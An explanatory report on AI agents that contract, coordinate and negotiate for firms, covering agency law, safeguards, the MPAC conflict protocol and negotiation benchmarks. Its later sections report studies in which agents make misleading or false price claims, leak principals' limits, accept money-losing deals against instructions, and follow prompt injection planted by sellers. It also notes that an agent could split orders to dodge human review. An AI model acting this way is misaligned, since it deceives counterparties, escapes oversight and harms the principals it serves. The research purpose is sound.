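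Under article 5, the absence of human review can't by itself invalidate a contract. Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. Who that is may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The attribution holds even if the result was unexpected. Under article 10, a party can't escape its obligations merely because it used an automated system.

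### When an unwanted deal binds the principal

If the buyer were human, the answer would depend on the buyer's authority. The buyer has actual authority to do what the manufacturer's instructions reasonably suggest the manufacturer wants. The buyer has apparent authority if the manufacturer's conduct gives the supplier good reason to think the buyer may place the order. Apparent authority can bind the manufacturer even to an order it had privately forbidden, unless the supplier knew or should have known of the restriction.

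It is unclear whether these doctrines apply to software. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, argues that an AI agent is not a legal agent. She considers it an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys (described in Mik, 2026, *A Warning on Agentic AI*). On this view, the purchasing agent's order would be the manufacturer's own message, sent with a complicated tool.

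This view doesn't necessarily help the manufacturer escape a deal. Courts usually judge agreement by what the other party could reasonably understand, not by private intentions. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to honour the $18,400 order that its agent placed after a manager cut the limit to $18,000, unless the supplier knew about the cut. UNCITRAL also treats automated systems as tools, but it leaves agency law in place because the person using the tool may be acting for someone else. If a vendor runs the purchasing agent, the vendor may be the manufacturer's legal agent even if the software isn't.

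The manufacturer has a better chance of escaping an absurd order. Suppose its agent orders 40,000 valves for $1.8 million, although the manufacturer has bought 400 a month for years. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to leave out, would prevent the supplier from relying on this order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the manufacturer didn't expect it. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as strange results from a working system. It wouldn't help with the $400 overspend, because an $18,400 order looks normal to the supplier. American contract law can also release a party from a serious mistake that the other side knew about.

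However, it may be hard to say what the supplier knew if only its agent saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the majority considered what the programmer had known and found nothing that would justify undoing the trades.

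This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decides how it will respond to each order. Suppose the sales agent writes in its reasoning that 40,000 is probably a typing error, and then accepts the order. A court might treat that reasoning as the supplier's knowledge, or it might consider only what the supplier's employees knew. UNCITRAL discussed a rule on the state of mind of a system's user but left the matter to judges.

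Courts do not appear to have issued a reported decision on a contract that language-model agents negotiated for both sides. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how courts and regulators are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. But a customer misled by a chatbot is in a different position from a firm whose own agent could have checked the terms, and some claims over invented policies fall outside contract law. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling, which was about anti-hacking laws, doesn't settle whether a software agent can have apparent authority, or who bears the loss if a third party's hidden instructions make an agent accept a bad deal.

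### Comparing safeguards

The firms can avoid many of these questions by preventing misunderstandings or catching them early. Reid and colleagues recommend several safeguards, which differ in the resources they require and the mistakes they catch.

| Safeguard | Cost | Delay for each order | Effect on "delivery 30 June" | Effect on a mistaken order for 40,000 valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Staff must negotiate the definitions and keep them current | None | Prevents the dispute if the firms define "delivery" | None |
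| Both agents restate the terms | A few more messages, and software to compare them | Seconds | Reveals the difference if each agent must name the event and place | Little, since both agents may confirm the wrong quantity |
| Human approval above a threshold | Staff time | Minutes to days | Little, since the manufacturer's manager would also read it as arrival | The manager would probably reject the order |
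| Cancellation period | The supplier risks losing a sale it had planned for | Hours to days before the order is final | None if the dispute appears only after June 30 | The manufacturer can withdraw if someone notices in time |

Restating terms won't reveal a misunderstanding if the agents only copy each other's words. Both could confirm "delivery June 30" and still mean different things by it. Each agent should separately fill in what has to happen, where and by when, using its own firm's definitions. If the purchasing agent writes "at our warehouse by June 30" and the sales agent writes "with the carrier by June 30", software can block the order until someone resolves the difference.

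Such a check can also have legal consequences. Under UETA, parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party skips the procedure and so misses an error, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of that error.

Human approval is expensive for small orders. If a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, each review costs $15. Reviews then pay for themselves only if they prevent a $1,500 loss at least once in every 100 orders. The approval threshold should apply to an agent's total orders from a supplier over some period. Otherwise, the agent could avoid review by splitting an $18,000 order in two.

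A 24-hour cancellation period does little harm if the valves aren't due for weeks, but it could be unacceptable if a production line has stopped. A purchasing agent could also abuse it by placing the same order with five suppliers and cancelling four of the orders the next day. A cancellation fee discourages this. The period is useless if nobody looks at the order before it ends, so the system should send a person a summary when the period begins.

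For the monthly valve order, the firms should define the terms that affect payment and have both agents restate them each time. They can reserve human approval and cancellation periods for orders that are unusually large or unlike earlier ones. The supply agreement should specify which message creates the contract, such as an order that both firms' order systems have signed. Until that message is sent, a sales agent that writes "deal" in a chat would normally commit neither firm, although the firms could still form a contract by their conduct if the supplier ships the valves and the manufacturer keeps them.

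## Resolving conflicts between agents with no common superior

Two agents can agree on what every message means and still have incompatible goals. For example, Alice's and Bob's coding agents both plan to edit the same login files, Alice's to fix the token check and Bob's to remove duplicated code. If the agents start from the same version, Bob's agent may copy the faulty check into a new shared function while Alice's agent is fixing the old copies. Whoever merges the edits may then keep Bob's version and bring the bug back.

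If their boss has left each engineer to govern their own agent, neither engineer can overrule the other. They need another way to decide which edit goes first, or whether to make both.

| Method | What it needs | How a party can exploit it | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A ranking that both sides accept in advance | Labelling routine work as urgent | The top-ranked agent never finishes |
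| First come, first served | A shared record of claims | Claiming files early, or claiming too many | Two agents each hold a file the other needs |
| Bidding for tasks | Someone to announce tasks, and bids that are comparable | Promising too much, or hiding other work | Nobody bids |
| Voting | At least three voters, and a rule on who they are | Adding agents to gain votes | Ties, or voters who stay away |
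| Agreement between principals | Time and goodwill on both sides | Refusing until the other side gives way | Either side can refuse forever |
| Arbiter named in advance | A person or body that both sides accept | Escalating every small dispute | The arbiter is absent or overloaded |

### Fixed priority and order of arrival

The team could decide that security fixes always go before tidying. Alice's agent would then edit first, and Bob's agent would work from the result. The rule requires no discussion during a conflict, but it gives Bob's agent a reason to describe its work as a security fix. The label should therefore come from somewhere neither agent controls, such as a bug tracker that only staff can edit.

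Even an arbitrary order can help. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork at once, the group is deadlocked and nobody can eat. When agents moved simultaneously and couldn't exchange messages, five models from 2025 deadlocked in 25% to 90% of runs.

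Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest deadlock rate. With an added paragraph instructing even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first, none of its 20 runs deadlocked. With so few runs, the true rate under this rule could still be as high as 16%, but the result fits what computer scientists have known since the 1960s about preventing deadlock. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but one round barely helped, leaving the rate at 86.7%.

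Software often enforces "first come, first served" with locks. The first agent to open a file keeps others out until it has finished. A database holds a lock for milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold one for minutes while its model runs. The main alternative is to let all the agents work at once, then reject a change if something it relied on has since changed.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten pairs of office and server tasks designed to conflict. Without coordination, the agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. Locks fixed most of the errors but caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, so the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have one at a time. Rejecting outdated work was slower than working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), because agents often had to restart.

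Their own method ranks the agents before they start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, the lower-ranked agent receives a notice and repairs only the affected part of its work. The method was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn, and its results were correct almost as often. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. The ranking is essential because two agents that react to each other's changes may revise their work forever. However, every action has to pass through the same software, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between two.

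*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a way to avoid endless revision without ranking the agents. After rejecting an agent's outdated edit, the software briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that it can finish before anyone else changes the file again.

### Reaching the same decision without negotiating

A fixed ranking ignores how much each side loses by giving way. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested whether agents could take these losses into account without discussing them. Two to six simulated robots had to reach different goals on a grid. Each robot's model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged rankings once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and after a second disagreement the software chose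 at random.

For example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Under a rule that favours the lower-numbered robot, robot 1 goes to G and robot 2 goes to H, so the team finishes after 8 steps. If both robots choose robot 2 for G instead, robot 2 arrives in 4 steps and robot 1 reaches H in 5, so the team finishes after 5.

Seven models generated 8,511 conflicts. With each of five models, the robots agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best model, Gemma 4 12B, reached 99.0%. With every model, teams finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under the lower-number rule.

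Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, did badly. They agreed at the first attempt in 70.7% and 60.6% of conflicts, and their teams took 17.07 and 17.36 steps on average. A simple program that chose the nearest goals without a language model took 16.11 steps, and the best possible assignment took 13.17. Poor initial rankings must have contributed as well as disagreement, because both models took more than 18 steps under the same lower-number rule that the simple program used to break ties.

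The robots in each team ran identical copies of one model, shared one objective and knew this. Alice's and Bob's agents may run different models and have different tasks. In a dispute between a manufacturer and a supplier, each agent might name itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents within one organization. Firms could still adopt its last step, drawing lots after two failed attempts, because this guarantees that a dispute ends. Drawing lots suits disputes where either outcome is tolerable, such as which of two trucks unloads first.

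### Bidding for tasks

Bidding can prevent some conflicts by deciding who does the work before anyone starts. The best-known method is the Contract Net, which Smith designed for networks of cooperating computers (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). It has three main steps.

1. A manager, meaning an agent with a task to assign, announces the task. The announcement describes the work, who may bid, what a bid must contain and the deadline.
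2. Potential contractors compare announcements from several managers and bid on the tasks that suit them.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough.

An agent is a "manager" or "contractor" only for a particular task, so it can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. Neither side can force a contract on the other. On the software team, Alice's agent might bid to remove duplicate code because it already has the login files open. If it wins, the conflict disappears because one agent does both jobs.

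Smith's computers all worked toward the same goal. Sandholm (1993) extended the method to dispatch centres belonging to different companies, which can pay each other to take over deliveries. A centre bids its marginal cost, the extra cost of adding a delivery to its existing routes. Suppose one company would save $80 by giving up a delivery, and another has a truck passing the address and can make it for $30. The transfer saves them $50 in total.

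Bids in Sandholm's system were binding, so a centre with several bids pending had to be able to honour all of them. The system therefore told losing bidders they were free to use their trucks elsewhere. Some centres also received announcements faster than they could evaluate them, so Sandholm had those centres ignore old announcements.

Competing bidders may lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* analyses agents that hide some of their tasks. For example, a carrier could conceal that its truck already passes the address and charge for the whole trip. Bids from language-model agents are also hard to compare because, as *COALESCE* (2025) points out, the agents' skills are often qualitative and their results uncertain. A bid of "I can clean up the login code in ten minutes" gives little indication of how good the result will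 be.

There is little evidence on how such agents bid in practice. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) tested Contract Net-style negotiations with up to 12 contractors, but the contractors were scripted programs standing in for language models. The tests measured how well the messaging system handled the traffic, so they can't show whether real agents would bid honestly or accurately.

Bidding also doesn't settle every conflict. It can determine who removes the duplicate code, but not whether the team should remove it this week if Alice objects.

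### Voting

A vote between Alice and Bob would tie, because each would vote for their own plan. Other engineers' agents could break the tie, but then the team has to decide who may vote. If every agent has a vote, Bob can gain ten votes by starting ten more agents. Giving each principal one vote prevents this, as long as the team knows whom each agent acts for.

A majority of agents can be wrong even if every agent votes honestly. Suppose three agents judge whether an edit is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% if they all make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that shared training and exposure to each other's answers can lead many agents to the same wrong conclusion.

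Voters can also obstruct a decision by not taking part. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a 1994 study in which members of a group that needed a two-thirds majority disrupted the process through strategic absences. Counting only the votes cast by a deadline would reduce this problem, though it could let a small minority decide.

Voting seems most useful on a platform whose members have agreed to accept majority decisions on common rules. It is a poor way to settle a contract between two firms, because a supplier that loses a vote on the price has not agreed to sell.

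### Agreement between principals and arbitration

Alice and Bob can also talk. They may know things that no rule anticipated, for example that another team will replace the whole login system next week. But talking takes the time that their agents were supposed to save, and the person who can wait longer has an advantage. Bob could demand a favour before letting Alice go first, because his tidying can wait a month and she has to fix her security bug sooner. Similar pressure arises when agents bargain over a price.

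An arbiter can end the dispute even if the two sides don't agree on the outcome. The engineers could choose their team lead, and two firms could name someone in their supply agreement. They should choose the arbiter before a dispute arises, because afterwards each side will want whoever it expects to rule in its favour. The agreement should also set a deadline, name a substitute and limit the arbiter's powers. For example, an arbiter of editing disputes may decide whose change goes first but shouldn't be able to give either agent access to new files.

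These methods work well in sequence. A priority rule can settle the common cases, the principals can have a short time to settle the others, and the arbiter can decide any they leave unsettled.

### How MPAC handles the coding conflict

MPAC, which Qian and colleagues published in April 2026, provides the conflict messages that A2A lacks. It has 21 types of message in five layers:

- **Session:** agents join, identify themselves and receive roles.
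- **Intent:** agents announce what they plan to do.
- **Operation:** agents propose changes or report those they have made.
- **Conflict:** the software reports overlaps, and agents respond or escalate.
- **Governance:** rules determine who may resolve a dispute.

A program called the session coordinator receives the messages and puts all changes and decisions into a single order. Qian and colleagues tested the protocol with two Claude agents in the roles of Alice's and Bob's agents. The two shared a small web application with deliberate bugs, and their exchange went as follows.

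1. Both agents join, and the coordinator tells them the session's rules and their roles.
2. Each agent announces its intent before editing anything. The announcement gives a goal, the files it will change, a priority and an expiry time. Alice's agent lists two login files, and Bob's lists those two and a third.
3. The coordinator compares the lists, finds two files on both and sends a conflict report. The report names the agents involved and classifies the problem as an overlap of medium severity.
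4. Each agent responds to the report. It can mark the report as seen, accept it or dispute it. Alice's agent argues that the security fix should go first, and Bob's agent agrees.
5. Alice's agent makes its change and reports it with a hash of each file before and after. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which in practice changes whenever the contents do.
6. Bob's agent submits a change with hashes of the original files. These no longer match, so the coordinator rejects the change as stale. Bob's agent fetches the new files, redoes its work and submits it again.

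If Bob's agent had disputed the report, the agents could have escalated the conflict to an arbiter. Before escalation, only an owner or arbiter may issue a binding resolution. After escalation, only an arbiter or the party the dispute was escalated to may do so. The coordinator rejects resolutions from anyone else and won't let an agent appoint itself arbiter. In another test, two agents refused to give way, and a third Claude agent settled the dispute as arbiter.

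If nobody resolves the dispute in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects all changes to them, but the agents can continue working elsewhere. The default time limit in the reference software is 300 seconds, according to its PyPI download page, *mpac-protocol*.

A freeze prevents the two agents from overwriting each other, but it benefits whoever wants the files left as they are. Bob's agent could dispute the security fix, wait five minutes and leave the bug in place. For urgent repairs, the team should either name an arbiter who can respond within the time limit or let the fix go ahead while the dispute continues.

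### Conflicts that announcements miss

MPAC's coordinator detects overlaps by comparing the files that agents list, so it can miss many conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) studied 715 pairs of code changes, 167 of which conflicted when merged. In 79 of those conflicts (47.3%), the two agents' own edits had no file in common.

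The likely explanation is that the agents started from different versions of the code, so a merge also had to reconcile older changes. When Subramanian and colleagues applied only the agents' own edits to a common version, all 48 cases they could reconstruct merged cleanly. A trial merge typically took 0.02 seconds, so they recommend testing every pair when the test is this fast, instead of guessing from file lists which pairs will conflict.

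A trial merge finds only clashes in the text, though. Lyu and colleagues describe one agent that replaced a faulty software version on several services while a second agent prepared a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version just before the first replaced it. The agents changed different things and both reported success, but the test copy still contained the fault.

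Agents should therefore announce what they rely on as well as what they plan to change. In this case, the second agent would have listed the service it was copying, and the coordinator could have told it about the repair.

### Approval before a change or notice after it

MPAC sessions can use a pre-commit or a post-commit model. Under the pre-commit model, an agent proposes a change, waits for the coordinator's approval, makes the change and reports it. Under the post-commit model, the agent makes the change first and then reports it. If a conflict is found later, someone may have to make another change to undo the damage.

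Qian and colleagues recommend approval in advance for work between organizations and say notice afterwards suits a team whose members trust each other. Whether anyone can reverse the action seems at least as important. Bob can restore an old version of a file in seconds, but a supplier can't easily recall 400 valves that are already on a truck.

Lyu and colleagues' software makes this distinction for each tool. An edit with a known way to undo it takes effect immediately, while a payment or an outside email waits until all higher-ranked agents have finished. An MPAC session has to use one model throughout. Two firms that want both could run separate sessions, one for editing a shared delivery plan and another for placing orders under it.

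### What the benchmark shows

Qian and colleagues also measured how much time MPAC saves. Three Claude agents reviewed a code change affecting three connected modules, one per agent. In the baseline, the agents worked one after another with a human mediating, and dealt with conflicts afterward. With MPAC, they announced their intents and worked in parallel.

| Time in seconds | Baseline | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
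| Total, from start to finish | 131.76 | 27.38 |
| Coordination overhead, added across agents | 68.65 | 3.02 |
| Waiting for the model's answers, added across agents | 63.11 | 57.13 |

Coordination overhead, which includes waiting for other agents and redoing work, fell by 95.6%. The time spent on the model's answers changed little, so shorter answer times alone don't explain why the agents finished sooner.

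This was a single run of one task with one model, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline was also slow by design. Even with no coordination overhead, agents working one after another would have needed 63 seconds, so some of the improvement comes from working in parallel. A fairer comparison would include three parallel agents that follow a simple priority rule. The time saved also depends on how quickly people answer in the baseline.

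The benchmark reports how long the reviews took but not how good they were, and in Lyu and colleagues' tests, uncoordinated agents were the fastest and usually got the wrong result. Agents for rival firms might exaggerate their priority, list files they don't need or hold out for a concession, but the three reviewers had no reason to do so. Qian and colleagues ran 66 tests of attempts to get around the rules, such as unauthorized resolutions, but these covered the software's checks and not how agents negotiate.

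### Who runs the coordinator

MPAC has no orchestrator that assigns work, but whoever runs the coordinator has some central power. The coordinator decides the order of changes, detects conflicts, grants roles and, under the pre-commit model, approves each change. In the reference software, one participant hosts the coordinator and a shared folder on their own machine and can set the policy on roles. If the host sets no policy, every participant is an ordinary contributor, and apparently only the coordinator can close a dispute.

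Suppose the manufacturer hosts the coordinator for a session in which its agent and the supplier's agent edit a shared delivery schedule. The manufacturer could delay the supplier's messages so that its own changes arrive first, or make one of its managers the only arbiter. MPAC's design assumes that the coordinator behaves properly, so it offers the supplier limited protection. Even with an honest host, neither side is allowed to change the schedule while the coordinator is down.

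Alice and Bob can solve this fairly easily by having their company run the coordinator and making their team lead the arbiter. The two firms could pay a neutral party to host the coordinator, which might be worthwhile if their agents edit shared plans every day. For occasional use, one firm could host the session and the other could choose the arbiter from a list both have approved. Both firms should sign the policy on roles before the session starts and keep their own signed copies of every message, including the coordinator's replies. If the supplier's copy shows it sent a change at 10:02 and the coordinator recorded it at 10:20, the supplier at least has grounds for a complaint.

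MPAC's PyPI page describes it as experimental and not yet stable enough for production use between different systems. The reference software also accepts participants without credentials by default. Firms could already write MPAC's rules on announcements, stale changes and arbitration into their supply agreement and enforce them with their existing order systems.

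## Setting limits for agents that bargain with each other

A priority rule for ordering edits can't determine what 400 valves should cost. The manufacturer will pay at most $50 per valve, and the supplier will accept no less than $40. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The $10 gap between them puts $4,000 at stake. At $46 per valve, the manufacturer pays $1,600 less than its maximum, and the supplier receives $2,400 more than its minimum. Each $1 increase in the price per valve moves $400 from the manufacturer to the supplier.

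If the purchasing agent reveals its limit, the price could rise to $50 and wipe out the manufacturer's gain. If it keeps the limit secret but runs on a weaker model and settles at $47.50, the manufacturer loses $600. The manufacturer's order system would approve both purchases, because neither exceeds the limit. A spending limit prevents deals that are worse than no deal, but it doesn't ensure a good price.

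### When the other side knows the limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit. In this benchmark, AI agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person. The counterparty is a fixed program that concedes a little each round. If the agent states its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stops conceding. A rule-based agent that kept its limit secret captured 70% of the available gain on average. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced its share to zero. In the valve purchase, a similar loss would raise the price from about $43 to $50.

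Liu also tested 17 open-weight models, which disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

The program is deliberately harsher than today's agents, which often fail to exploit the information they have. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model buy and sell groceries. Both agents named a price and sent a message in each of up to six rounds. In some games, one agent had both price limits, while the other had its own limit and only a range for its opponent's. The uninformed agent took most of the gain with all five models, although game theory predicts that the informed agent will. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70% of the gain, and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%.

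The agents' offers help explain this. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed agent opened with a price that its opponent could not accept, which worked like a tough bargaining position. Informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. For example, a purchasing agent might open at $36 if it doesn't know the supplier's $40 floor, but at $41 if it does.

This is a weak argument for revealing a limit. A supplier could easily write a program like Liu's, which only has to recognize a stated maximum and quote it as the price. The manufacturer can't tell in advance whether it will face such a program or a lenient language model.

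Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested a different arrangement, in which both sides learn the same thing. They compared telling both agents the exact limits with telling them only that an acceptable price exists. They scored each deal as

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

where v is the buyer's limit, c is the seller's and p is the price. An equal split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. The valve deal at $46 would score 0.96.

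In negotiations of up to six messages, full disclosure improved the average score for seven of the ten models. For Grok 4.7, it raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made the deals very unequal. Sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer (equivalent to a valve price of $49.87) and 17.4% when they responded ($41.74).

A marketplace could collect both agents' limits and tell them only whether the limits overlap. This would save the agents from negotiating when no deal is possible. Publishing everyone's limits seems riskier. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realized 64.1% of the possible gains under full disclosure, compared with 94.6% when they knew only how the participants ranked.

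### Misleading messages

Agents also try to influence what other agents believe about their limits. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games, a seller that could accept $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. A language model rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. All five models averaged below 2, the score for withholding information without lying. The ratings mostly reflected misleading claims, although a second judging model found outright lies more often.

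Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to get the best price for itself made it less honest, even though the training didn't reward deception. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the bargaining range, or $4.50 a valve. One version of the trained seller charged more on average than the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A price check outside the model would have prevented those losses.

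This experiment used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently. Still, a firm that buys an agent advertised as a tough negotiator should ask how the vendor trained it and whether anyone tested its honesty afterwards.

### Project Deal

The effects of unequal agents also appear in a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and what negotiating style the agent should use. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated in a Slack channel without consulting its owner.

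Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

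Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Using Opus instead of Haiku as the seller raised the price by $2.68 on average, and using Opus as the buyer lowered it by $2.45. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The estimates cover only completed sales, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

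Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a moderate preference might also not show up in a group this small.

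Instructions to bargain hard had little measurable effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy.

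The participants were employees of the company that makes both models, and they had volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues. One participant asked the agent to be nice and avoid haggling. Firms with thousands of dollars at stake would probably give different instructions, and their counterparties might use models from other companies.

### Comparing agents with game theory

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to simulate trade between companies. In their main setup, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Most prompts state how quickly delay reduces the value of each side's profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a $1,000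 profit is worth $900 if the agents agree in the second round.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations and compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. In the main 2,160 negotiations, which paired copies of the same model, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. After discounting for delay, they kept only 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. A round between agents takes seconds, so real firms would rarely lose this much from delay.

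Unprofitable deals are a more practical concern. The prompts told agents to reject any deal that would lose money. The strongest models always obeyed, but the weakest group accepted such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer paid more than the goods were likely to earn. A short program could have calculated the expected profit and blocked the deal. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models but did not test one, because they wanted to see how the models behaved without safeguards.

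They also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models had an advantage. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer received 35.2% of the gain. When the models switched roles, the buyer received 52.3%. If the same shares applied to the valves, the price would be $46.48 with the weaker model buying and $44.77 with the stronger one, a difference of $684 on the order.

However, a vendor's best model doesn't always win against another vendor's best. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. The manufacturer should test its agent against several models that suppliers are likely to use, instead of choosing its own model by the highest general benchmark score.

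The stated discount factors also strongly affected how buyers and sellers split the gain. Buyers received 70.9% of it when the prompts made them much more patient than sellers, and 40.2% when the prompts made sellers much more patient. This suggests that economic instructions can matter even if the tone of a negotiation doesn't. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but all the factors they varied explained only about 15% of the total variation. Each agent's prompt also stated how patient the other side was, whereas a real supplier would probably keep its deadlines secret.

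### First offers and planted claims

An agent that collects several quotes can choose badly before it starts to bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met certain requirements, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid.

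When the customer's agent started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists of search results made choices worse. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. They rarely accepted the third, so the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the purchasing agent behaved this way, a supplier that offered valves at $48 within a second could beat one that offered them at $42 a minute later, costing the manufacturer $2,400. The acceptance rates alone do not show how much money the simulated customers lost.

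Bansal and colleagues also let businesses plant false claims in their descriptions. The businesses invented awards or reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or used prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

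Those models are now old, but the weaknesses remain. In Liu's tests, open-weight models followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price premium a seller's marketing message can offset. Its shopping agents responded to some messages but not others, and they strongly favoured options that came first. *PriceBench* (2026) tests for the problem first, and a model must pass before its choices count as evidence of what it prefers.

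The opening price can also influence the result when there is only one seller. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents generally paid more for a camera when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. They paid less when the buyer made the first offer. But Liang and Xu found almost no advantage to going first, and in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments the advantage usually shrank as negotiations got longer. With full disclosure and only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain if they opened and 0.4% if they responded. With six messages, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. The manufacturer should probably have its agent make the first offer, and should avoid negotiations that allow only one offer and a yes-or-no reply.

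### Checking negotiation messages over A2A

A2A carries offers between agents but has no rules for bargaining. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose adding a program that checks each message before delivering it. The program rejects messages that break the negotiation's rules, such as offers whose shares add up to more than the whole. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the program delivers the message but flags it.

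In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. An even split gives them a total value of 300, or 75% of the maximum of 400, which they get if each takes all of its preferred good. The table shows the average percentage of this maximum that agents achieved when they reached agreement.

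| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With 30 trials in each condition, only the larger model's improvement from the fixed format is clearly more than chance. The checks mainly made results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model and from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one.

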